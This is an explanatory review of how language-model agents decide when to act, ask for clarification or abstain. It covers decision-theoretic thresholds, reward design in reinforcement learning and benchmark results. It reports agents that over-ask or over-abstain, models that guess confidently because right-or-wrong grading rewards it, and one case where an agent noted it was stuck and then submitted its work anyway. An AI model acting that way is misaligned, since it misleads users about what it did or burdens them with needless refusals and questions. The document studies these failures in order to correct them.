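# How training incentives lead language-model agents to ask for help too rarely or too often

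## When an agent should act and when it should ask

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task in steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. It uses the result of each step to help choose the next. People give these agents incomplete instructions. In an example from *Value of Information* by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), a request to "book a flight to London" omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. Even a more capable model could not work these out, so the agent has to guess or ask the person.

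In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* by Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), a coding agent building a daily sales report pauses to ask which time zone defines a business day. Suppose the company has its head office in Sydney and runs its servers on UTC, the international reference time. An order placed at 8 a.m. on Monday in Sydney then falls on Sunday by the server's clock, and the choice of time zone changes almost every figure in the report.

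Escalation means passing a decision from the agent to a person. When the agent asks about the time zone, it is asking a clarifying question, which requests information about what the user wants. When it later asks whether it may run a script it has prepared that would overwrite last year's sales table with recalculated days, it is making an approval request, which seeks permission for an action the agent has already chosen. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an approval request should name the specific action and what it will change, so that the person authorises something concrete instead of clicking through a vague warning. The agent might also make a deferral, which means handing the whole job to someone else, such as the company's data engineer, or to a stronger model.

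Abstention can look much like these, since the agent again does not go ahead, but here it reports that it cannot produce the figures and stops without waiting for an answer. Usage of the term varies. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which sorts the situations where an agent should hold back into eight scenarios, uses "abstention" for clarifying, refusing and seeking confirmation alike. The narrower sense is worth keeping because an agent that abstains cannot finish the task, whereas one that asks still can if it receives an answer.

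### The break-even rule

Whether the agent should ask about the time zone depends on four quantities. A correct report is worth V. A wrong one does L of harm, perhaps because a manager relies on it to order stock. Without asking, the agent picks the right time zone with probability p. Asking reduces the value of the outcome by c, which covers the interruption, the time spent answering and any delay to the task. We assume for now that the answer makes success certain.

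Acting alone earns pV − (1 − p)L on average. Asking earns V − c. Asking is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p)(V + L) > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/(V + L).

This is the break-even rule. The left side of the first inequality is the expected loss from acting alone, compared with a correct report. V and L appear together because a mistake both loses the gain and causes the damage.

With V = 1 and L = 4, the rule gives these thresholds. The last column is for an agent with an 85% chance of being right, which earns an average of 0.25 by acting alone.

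| Cost of asking, c | Ask when p is below | Asking earns | Better choice at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (always, short of certainty) | 1 | ask |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | ask |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | act |
| 5 or more | 0 (never) | −4 or less | act |

The rule compares only asking and acting, so it suits a task that must be done. If the agent is free to drop the report, it should never ask a question that carries a penalty above 1, because dropping the report earns zero and asking earns less.

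Under-escalation is acting alone when asking would have been better, even after subtracting the penalty c for asking. If c = 0.5 and the agent has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, acting has an expected value of −0.5 and asking has a value of 0.5, so an agent that acts gives up 1 unit. Over-escalation is asking when acting would have been better. At p = 0.96, acting has an expected value of 0.8, so an agent that asks gives up 0.3. A needless question can lose at most c, while a reckless guess can lose nearly V + L, but an agent may have many more occasions to ask needlessly than to guess recklessly. Both errors are defined by the odds at the time of the decision, so an agent that guesses at 70% and happens to be right has still under-escalated. Neither error can be detected just by counting questions.

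DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold but count costs slightly differently. They assign no cost to a correct action, one cost to a wrong action and another to the human labour of an escalation. The threshold is then one minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 75%. With V = 1, L = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 80% because an error loses the value of success as well as causing damage, so its total cost is five times that of asking.

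They also show that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of p shifts its effective threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 that overestimates p by 0.1 will act whenever the true p exceeds 0.7. When the true p is 0.75, it loses an average of 0.25 each time it acts instead of asking. An agent that underestimates p by 0.1 keeps asking until the true p reaches 0.9.

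### When the answer may be wrong

People misremember, misread the question or reply in haste. Let r be the probability that the agent succeeds once it has the answer and acts on it. Asking then earns rV − (1 − r)L − c, and the condition becomes

(r − p)(V + L) > c, or p < r − c/(V + L).

If V = 1, L = 4, c = 0.5 and answers are right 90% of the time, the agent should ask when its probability of acting correctly is below 0.8. If answers were always right, the threshold would be 0.9. The same formula applies to deferral, with r as the success rate of whoever takes over the task.

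A question is useless if no reply would change what the agent does, even if asking has no downside. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the report should follow Sydney time, UTC is the only alternative, and the user's reply has a 75% chance of being correct whichever time zone is right. If the user replies "Sydney", the agent's confidence in Sydney rises to about 92%. If the user replies "UTC", it falls to about 57%, but Sydney is still the better choice, so the agent builds the same report either way.

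Dong and colleagues generalize this. For each possible answer to its question, the agent calculates the value of the best action it could take after hearing that answer. It averages these values, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of the best action it could take now. The difference is the value of information, and the agent should ask only if it exceeds c. The calculation needs one more element for approval requests, because permission is different from information. In the model of *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), only a verified act of consent changes what the agent may do, however sure it is of what the user wants.

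### Chow's rule for declining to answer

In an older version of the problem, a system can answer or decline but cannot ask a question. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some too worn or smudged to identify, and weighted the consequences of the system's decisions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for rejecting a character and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. A subfield has grown from this work. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey models that may decline to predict, and distinguish inputs that are ambiguous from inputs that are too unlike anything in the training data.

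Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, derive the rule for an agent that answers clinicians' questions from a hospital database. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −λ, and withholding an answer that the database could have supplied scores 0. Answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which beats zero when p exceeds

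t* = λ/(1 + λ).

For λ = 1, 4 and 9 the thresholds are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

This is the break-even rule when declining earns nothing. If V = 1, L = λ and c = 1, asking earns V − c = 0, the same as declining, and the threshold 1 − c/(V + L) becomes 1 − 1/(1 + λ) = λ/(1 + λ). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses another version of Chow's rule, where c is an explicit penalty for rejection and the system accepts its most probable label only if the probability exceeds 1 − c. A penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, the same as λ = 4, where declining forfeits one of the five points that separate a right answer from a wrong one.

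The sales report shows why the two thresholds should not be confused. With L = 4, an agent that can only answer or decline should answer when p is at least 0.8. If it can also ask, at c = 0.5, it should ask whenever p is below 0.9. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the agent should therefore ask if someone is there to reply and answer if not.

In Song and colleagues' results, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, averaged +0.08 per question at λ = 1 and −3.02 at λ = 9 when nothing stopped it from answering. A system that refused every question would have scored +0.03 in both cases, because the database could not answer some of the questions and refusing those was correct. Stating the threshold in the prompt is not guaranteed to fix this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items although the instructed threshold was 10%. *Can Language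 Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its own scoring rule gives the model an incentive to answer only above a threshold, but does not give it an accurate estimate of p.

### Horvitz and the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing

The idea of calculating whether a program should act or ask goes back at least to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). "Mixed-initiative" describes software in which either the user or the program may take the next step. The paper's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment without asking.

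Horvitz assigns each option two utilities, one for a user who wants the service and one for a user who does not. The expected utility of each option is then a straight line in p, the probability that the user wants the service, and the program should choose the option with the highest expected utility. An unwanted question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment, but asking before making a wanted appointment is worth less than simply making it. Asking therefore tends to be the best option when p is in the middle range, so the program should do nothing below a lower threshold, ask between the two thresholds, and act above the upper one.

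Suppose a wanted appointment gains V = 1, an unwanted one loses L = 4, doing nothing scores zero, and asking subtracts c = 0.5. LookOut should then do nothing when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.875, and act when p is higher. Once c reaches 0.8, asking is never the best choice. These thresholds differ from those for the sales report because LookOut gains nothing when the user says no, whereas any correct answer about the time zone leads to a finished report.

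The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the program does nothing. LookOut let people set the utilities themselves or enter the two thresholds directly.

In recent systems, a language model supplies the probabilities. Dong and colleagues have the model list what the user might mean, assign a probability to each reading and simulate the replies to a possible question. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers that the user may correct the agent after it has acted, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose the user always notices a wrong report,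 and the only loss is the trouble of correcting it, k. Asking is then worthwhile only when (1 − p)k > c. If a correction is no more trouble than a question, the agent should simply go ahead. On a set of household planning tasks, their agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In those trials, a language model played the user and a language model also supplied the agent's probabilities, so the results depend on how well such models guess what people want.

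### Reinforcement learning in brief

These methods run the calculation before each decision and leave the model unchanged. Other methods train the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's policy is the probability it gives each possible next step, such as a question, a line of code or a finished report, based on the conversation so far. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct, while a shaped reward also scores steps along the way, such as each question asked.

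Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose the model tries the sales report eight times and gets six right, with a correct report scoring 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.75, so the six correct attempts are 0.25 above it and become more likely, while the two failures are 0.75 below it and become less likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from them. The scores also determine how confident the model must be for answering to score better on average than abstaining, whether or not anyone chose that threshold. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, examines groups in which a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. This is Chow's rule with λ = 1, so the reward favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds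 one half, however much harm an error would do in use.

When an agent asks a question during training, someone has to reply, and training involves too many attempts for people to do this. A second language model, called a simulated user, replies instead. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (a POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden), give their simulated user the full task and let it reveal details only in its replies. One shopping task opens with "I need something to keep him busy", and the user wants a toy excavator truck. Their score rewards the assistant for ranking the true task high among fifteen candidates when it commits, and subtracts 0.02 for every turn of conversation, a penalty the researchers chose by hand. A question that raises the true task by one place in the ranking offsets the penalty for about five turns.

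## Why rewards for finished tasks discourage asking

Suppose the sales-report agent learns from an outcome reward of 1 for a correct report and 0 for anything else. Such rewards are common. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that leading search agents, which answer questions by looking things up over several steps, mostly learn from a right-or-wrong score. This reward doesn't penalise asking about the time zone, but an agent can still finish training without a habit of asking, because of the tasks it practised on and because nobody was there to reply. These two causes usually occur together and are easy to confuse, but the break-even rule can be used to tell them apart.

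### What the break-even rule shows about each cause

The first cause is training on tasks with complete instructions. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, point out that the usual benchmarks for coding and database agents supply such instructions and reward only correct execution. An agent trained on tasks like these has no reason to ask. If the instructions already say that the business day follows Sydney time, for example, the user's reply cannot improve the report. The chance of success after asking, r, is then no higher than p, the chance without asking, so asking is a mistake if it has even a slight downside. Never asking is the right policy for such tasks, but it causes trouble when someone gives the agent an incomplete request.

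Training on incomplete requests does not help if nobody replies. A coding environment, for example, might contain only files, a terminal and automatic tests. If the environment treats a question as the agent's final output, the attempt ends without a report and scores 0, while a guess would have scored p on average. If the attempt continues, the agent has used a turn, learned nothing and must still guess, so it scores p − c on average. Guessing immediately scores higher in both cases, however unsure the agent is.

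The outcome reward also does not include the harm done by a wrong report, so L = 0. An agent that guesses Sydney and happens to be right scores 1, the same as an agent that checked. This makes guessing more attractive than it should be, but asking can still earn a higher expected reward. If V = 1 and the user always answers correctly, asking is better when the agent's chance of guessing right is below the break-even threshold of 1 − c. The table compares the cases for V = 1.

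| Training environment | Guessing earns | Asking earns | Ask if p is below (c = 0.1) | Ask if p is below (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | p | p − c | never | never |
| Gap in the instructions, no reply, question ends the attempt | p | 0 | never | never |
| Gap in the instructions, no reply, attempt continues | p | p − c | never | never |
| Gap in the instructions, correct reply, L = 0 | p | 1 − c | 0.9 | 0.5 |
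| Gap in the instructions, correct reply, L = 4 | p − 4(1 − p) | 1 − c | 0.98 | 0.9 |

If training includes someone who can answer questions, an agent maximizing the outcome reward goes from never asking to asking whenever its confidence is below 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the penalty for asking, c. Counting the harm from a wrong guess, L, raises those thresholds to 0.98 and 0.9. Much of the failure to ask therefore comes from having no one in training who can answer, and the outcome reward alone does not explain it. If asking carries no penalty in training, the same reward favours asking whenever the agent has any doubt. Neglecting the harm matters most when the penalty is large. At c = 0.5, an agent that is 70% sure should guess if L = 0 and ask if L = 4.

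Designers can avoid rewarding lucky guesses without estimating the harm from wrong ones. *StateAlign* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, ends an attempt with zero reward if the agent carries out the task before getting information it needs from the user. A successful attempt that reaches the task at step k earns 0.8^(k−1), reduced further if the agent makes extra calls, so asking one question before acting lowers the reward to 0.8. If lucky guesses counted, an agent more than 80% sure would do better to guess, but under this rule the guess earns nothing. Elfeki and colleagues limited lucky passes through their choice of test tasks, keeping a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking.

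### Questions that never appear in training

GRPO compares a model's attempts with one another, so it can make a question more likely only if some of the attempts contain one. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sales report. In two it asks about the time zone, and in six it guesses, correctly in four. If nobody replies and the two attempts with a question end there, the group's average score is 0.5. Those two score 0.5 below the average and the guesses average 0.17 above it, so the model will ask less often. If, under the same outcome reward, a user replies and both of those attempts end in a correct report, the group's average is 0.75. They now score 0.25 above it and the guesses average 0.08 below it, so the model will ask more often.

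Training a model with no respondent to answer its questions can leave it asking so rarely that adding a respondent later makes little difference. If the model asks in one attempt out of a hundred, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a question. In the rest, training compares guesses only with other guesses. The model may learn nothing even from a group that contains a question if the guesses also succeed. *InfoPO* (2026) describes this kind of stall.

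A bonus for asking has the same problem. An experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) began with a 4-billion-parameter agent that had trained for 90 steps with a simulated user who withheld nothing. Training then continued for 40 steps with a bonus of 0.1 added to the task reward. One version gave the bonus for any attempt to fill a gap, such as asking for missing information, and another gave it only when the agent recovered a withheld detail. The bonus changed the training signal in only 6.6% of groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions that followed the user's opening message and filled no gap.

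### Right-or-wrong grading and the value of a guess

The argument about lucky guesses closely parallels one about why language models confidently state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing is the better strategy, because a random date has about one chance in 365 of scoring 1, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

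Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test grades answers as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never a model's best response. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has an expected score above zero. If two models have the same knowledge, one that guesses when unsure will rank higher than one that abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and passes if its repair passes the tests.

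"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule with the threshold stated in the instructions.

The proof covers abstention, and it extends to clarifying questions only when grading stops at the question. Kalai and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to a request for clarification. If the exchange continues, however, the request can lead to a correct answer, which scores 1. At L = 0, abstaining is worse than guessing for every p above zero, but asking is worse for every such p only if no useful reply comes. Their definition of an error also excludes misunderstandings of what the user meant, which clarifying questions are meant to prevent. If a user asks about phones and means land lines, an answer about mobile phones does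 not count as an error, because nothing in the prompt shows what the user meant.

They argue from incentives and do not retrain a model under a different score, but others have done this for abstention. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the model Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained at first, was given a score of 1 for either answering correctly or expressing uncertainty. It then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia test, and 27.5% in GPQA, a science test. On the questions it still answered, its PopQA accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points to 40.2%, and its GPQA accuracy by 11.5 points to 60.9%. That reward on its own would favour abstaining on everything, so something else in the training must have kept the model answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for "I don't know" and finds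 that it directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A model's reluctance to abstain therefore depends at least partly on the score.

### Preference labels that stop at the first reply

Chat models also learn from human preferences. Annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next message, and training makes the preferred kind of message more likely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this discourages questions because annotators cannot see what a clarifying question would have led to. Here too, no one replies to the question before it is judged. A complete answer looks finished, even if it assumes something the user never said.

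Their remedy is to label the exchange after one more round of conversation. They used real search queries for which datasets record several correct answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. For each query, a model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each user, played by a simulator, replied to each question, and the model then gave that user a final answer. A question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. A good question can satisfy two users who mean different things, whereas a direct answer can satisfy only one of them. Ties went to the direct answer, so a question won only if it satisfied more users.

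Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that learned from the two-round labels scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9, while those that learned from a scorer built on 3.8 million single-turn preferences scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5. All of these models asked a question every time, so the gain of four to six points shows that the two-round labels select better questions, not that single-turn labels make models ask less.

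Another version could choose between asking and answering. Across the three underlying models, it asked about 12%, 40% and 43% of the time before preference training, and 56%, 57% and 61% afterwards. Training on the two-round labels raised the rate of asking, but Zhang and colleagues did not train this version on single-turn labels for comparison. The model based on Llama 2 was only slightly better than chance at choosing which queries to ask about, with an F1 of 24.3 against 23.4 for randomly chosen queries at the same overall rate.

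### CIGAsk: rewarding when to ask and what to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tests in the most detail how much an outcome reward teaches an agent when somebody answers the agent's questions. Its main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables and text, split into 15,087 training and 1,952 validation examples. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous and are labeled as such. In one example, the user asks for the operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, but the table gives amounts for both 2018 and 2019.

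The agent is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o plays the user. GPT-4o knows what the user meant, has instructions to push back on vague questions and must not reveal any figures. The agent may ask up to three questions before it answers. The method, which Li and colleagues call CIGAsk, trains it with GRPO, using five attempts per query and up to three kinds of reward:

- The outcome reward measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1.
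- The information-gain reward scores each question. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and again without it. The reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, with that difference limited to between −0.5 and 2.
- The ambiguity bonus depends on the label. Asking about an ambiguous query earns 0.3 and failing to ask loses 0.3. Asking about a clear query also loses 0.3, and answering it directly earns nothing extra.

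Ordinary GRPO applies one score to every word of an attempt, so training makes a useful question less likely if the agent then misreads the table. Li and colleagues attach the information-gain reward to the question itself, so a good question can get credit even if the attempt goes badly. They also trained versions without one or both of the added rewards.

| Version | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries | Answer score |
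|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt to ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Supervised training only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Outcome reward | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Outcome reward and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Outcome reward and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The agent prompted to ask every time did worse than the one that never asked. In an example from Li and colleagues, a prompted model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. A question like this leaves r no higher than p. The supervised model was trained to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, yet it answered every validation query directly.

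Reinforcement learning started from that supervised model, so the outcome reward slightly raised the rate of asking, from zero to 8.7% of ambiguous queries, rather than suppressing an existing habit. The user answered questions and the reward did not penalise them, so under the break-even rule the agent should have asked whenever a reply would improve its answer. It may have asked too rarely during training to learn the value of questions, or made poor use of the replies. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

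The ambiguity bonus made the largest difference because it rewards the question directly, even if the final answer is wrong. This also helps explain the needless questions. Let a be the probability that a query is ambiguous. Asking brings an average bonus of 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a), and not asking brings −0.3a, so asking earns more on average whenever a exceeds one third. An agent that maximises this bonus will therefore ask about many queries that are probably clear. If 16% of the validation queries are ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, about six in ten of the fully trained agent's questions concerned clear queries. But when the same method was applied to Google's Gemma-2-9B, the model asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

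Li and colleagues also varied the model that played the user during training, while keeping the rewards the same. When a 7-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o, the agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of ambiguous queries, almost as many as before. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it asked on 46.2%. In a check of eight conversations, the larger model's replies matched the user's true intention every time, while the smaller model's matched it once. Wrong answers from the user lower r, and the agent trained with the smaller model learned to ask about half as often.

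These results come from a single training run per version, using models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The replies come from cooperative simulated users, and the ambiguity bonus needs a label for every training query. The agent also answers questions about a document it already has, rather than spending an hour changing files, where the need to ask may appear only halfway through.

### How much evidence comes from agents

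There is little direct evidence that rewarding finished tasks makes agents ask less while they work. A convincing test would measure how often an agent asks about tasks with incomplete instructions before and after training on task success, once with a user who replies and once without. None of the experiments described so far does this for long tasks.

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) write in *SpeakRL* that it is uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can lead agents to ask useful questions. They trained an agent for travel and restaurant bookings by rewarding only the format and quality of its questions, and its success rate with simulated users rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. They did not train another version on task success alone, so the result cannot show what effect that reward would have had.

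In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a small shopping task in which an agent must work out which item a scripted user means. The user always replies to questions. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If two jackets fit the description, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that tells them apart and then choosing correctly scores 0.9. GRPO was less consistent at reaching the right number of questions than a method that trains a separate component to choose between asking and answering. The agents began by imitating an ideal questioner, so this result is also weak evidence of what a task reward does to an ordinary agent.

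The clearest collapse was in searching for information, which resembles asking but takes nobody's time. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents whose searching component learned from outcomes alone. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of test runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, even though the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%. The searching had not returned by step 500. An agent that was maximising its reward would not have given up an action that helped it, so the break-even rule cannot explain this collapse. It was a failure of the training process and may not carry over to questions for people.

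Elfeki and colleagues tested current models that could ask a simulated person for missing information, and most still did not request a large part of it. This fits the idea that models trained with no one to ask keep the habit of not asking once someone is available. But the result would also be the same if the models had never noticed that anything was missing.

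## How often current agents ask

Elfeki and colleagues published their test, HiL-Bench, in April 2026. Its 300 tasks come from two older benchmarks. Half are repairs to real software from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from BIRD that the agent must translate into SQL, a language for querying databases. Trained annotators created three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all, by removing or obscuring facts the agent needs.

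In 42% of the gaps, a value is missing. One database question concerns "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit for "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, a term people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions. One request is for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

In addition to its normal tools, the agent has one that sends a question to a simulated person. A language model (Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters) plays this person by comparing the question with the annotators' list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question therefore counts as needed only if it targets a planted gap, so even a sensible question about something the annotators did not list counts as needless.

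An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs, because most of the gaps can be found only after work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the database tasks with its usual tools, but 11% when it had only the task description and the asking tool.

### Scoring the questions with Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions on two measures. Precision is the share of its questions that target a planted gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

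Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent cannot raise its score much by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Recall is 80%, precision is 8%, and Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

The formula implicitly penalizes extra questions, by an amount that may not suit every task. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves all five gaps has a precision of 10% and an Ask-F1 of about 18%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of about 33%. The second agent scores higher even though it will almost certainly fail the task. By the break-even rule, the first agent did better if the burden of 50 questions is smaller than the value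 of the finished task.

### Results on HiL-Bench

Each model made three attempts at each task and passed if at least one was correct. The table shows how the models did when they had all the facts, and then when some facts were missing and they had a tool for asking for them.

| Tasks | Model | Passed, all facts given | Passed, could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
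| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| Software | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
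| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

(On the software tasks, the published Ask-F1 values are about 2 to 4 points lower than the formula gives for the recall and precision beside them.)

Pass rates fall much further than recall because an agent that misses one gap fails the task. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in about 15% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has about a 38% chance of finding all four at least once. Claude's pass rate on the database tasks was also 38%, though the match is partly luck. The same calculation gives about 5% for the software tasks, where Claude passed 12%.

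Every model found fewer than 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that general engineering practice offers a plausible default for almost any detail missing from a program, so the agent adopts it. A database question depends more on one organisation's customs, so a gap is a little easier to recognise.

Recall and precision also give a rough estimate of how many questions each agent asked. If every useful question resolved a different gap, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 1.4 questions per software task and Claude about 4.9, while the tasks had an average of 3.8 gaps. Claude asked more questions than there were gaps and still missed nearly two thirds of them, so it asked too many unhelpful questions and too few useful ones on the same tasks. Its question count alone would not have revealed either problem, because it was close to the number of gaps.

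Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The two GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without any sign of doubt. On the database tasks, between 73% and 93% of their tool errors were calls to the right tool with wrong values, and being able to ask hardly changed this. Claude often recognised the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of its failures in the category that the researchers call alignment, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Gemini tended to ask broad questions on the database tasks, but the replies helped it continue. Once it could ask, the share of its tool failures in which it left the work unfinished fell by 38 percentage points, while the share with wrong values rose by 44. On the software tasks, unfinished work became more common.

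### Newer products and stronger instructions

The models in that experiment ran inside SWE-Agent, a research harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools and standing instructions). In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks on newer models in the harnesses that people use at work. They paired Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, GPT-5.5 with Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Antigravity, and GLM-5.1 with OpenCode. The first three harnesses have a built-in tool for asking questions, and the researchers added one to OpenCode.

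With default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code passed 3%. The harnesses were partly responsible, because some strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code, when many of the gaps appear.

The researchers then added a file of advice on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt, and gave every agent an asking tool like the one in HiL-Bench. Codex's pass rate rose to 53% and Claude Code's to 15%. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask or fail the task, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. The same instruction added only 0.9 questions to Claude Code's average. Claude Code improved more when the researchers stopped allowing it to skip questions that the existing code seemed to answer. That change raised its pass rate by 22%, presumably a relative increase, since the rate never exceeded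 15%.

Codex's rate of asking rose ninefold after a change of wording, so its low default rate was not a limit on what GPT-5.5 could do. Elfeki and colleagues similarly found that training a smaller model with rewards for good questions improved both its recall and its precision. But every HiL-Bench task has gaps in its instructions, so telling an agent to ask will nearly always help there. The same order might produce many needless questions on tasks with complete instructions, which HiL-Bench does not include.

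### Gaps that the agent can sometimes fill by itself

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, included gaps that do not matter. In this test from February 2026, a language model deletes one or two details from a task that agents can otherwise do reasonably well. Agents then attempt the incomplete task several times with nobody to ask, and the results determine what kind of gap it is:

- An outcome-critical gap makes every attempt fail.
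- A divergent gap lets some attempts succeed, with results that vary.
- A benign gap makes no difference, because the agents reliably work out what is missing.

Some deletions create a different task instead of an incomplete one. If "users between the ages of 18 and 34" becomes "all users", nothing appears to be missing, so there is nothing to ask about. Pu and colleagues discarded these and kept 285 incomplete tasks, 121 with outcome-critical gaps, 94 with divergent gaps and 70 with benign gaps. The tasks come from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro.

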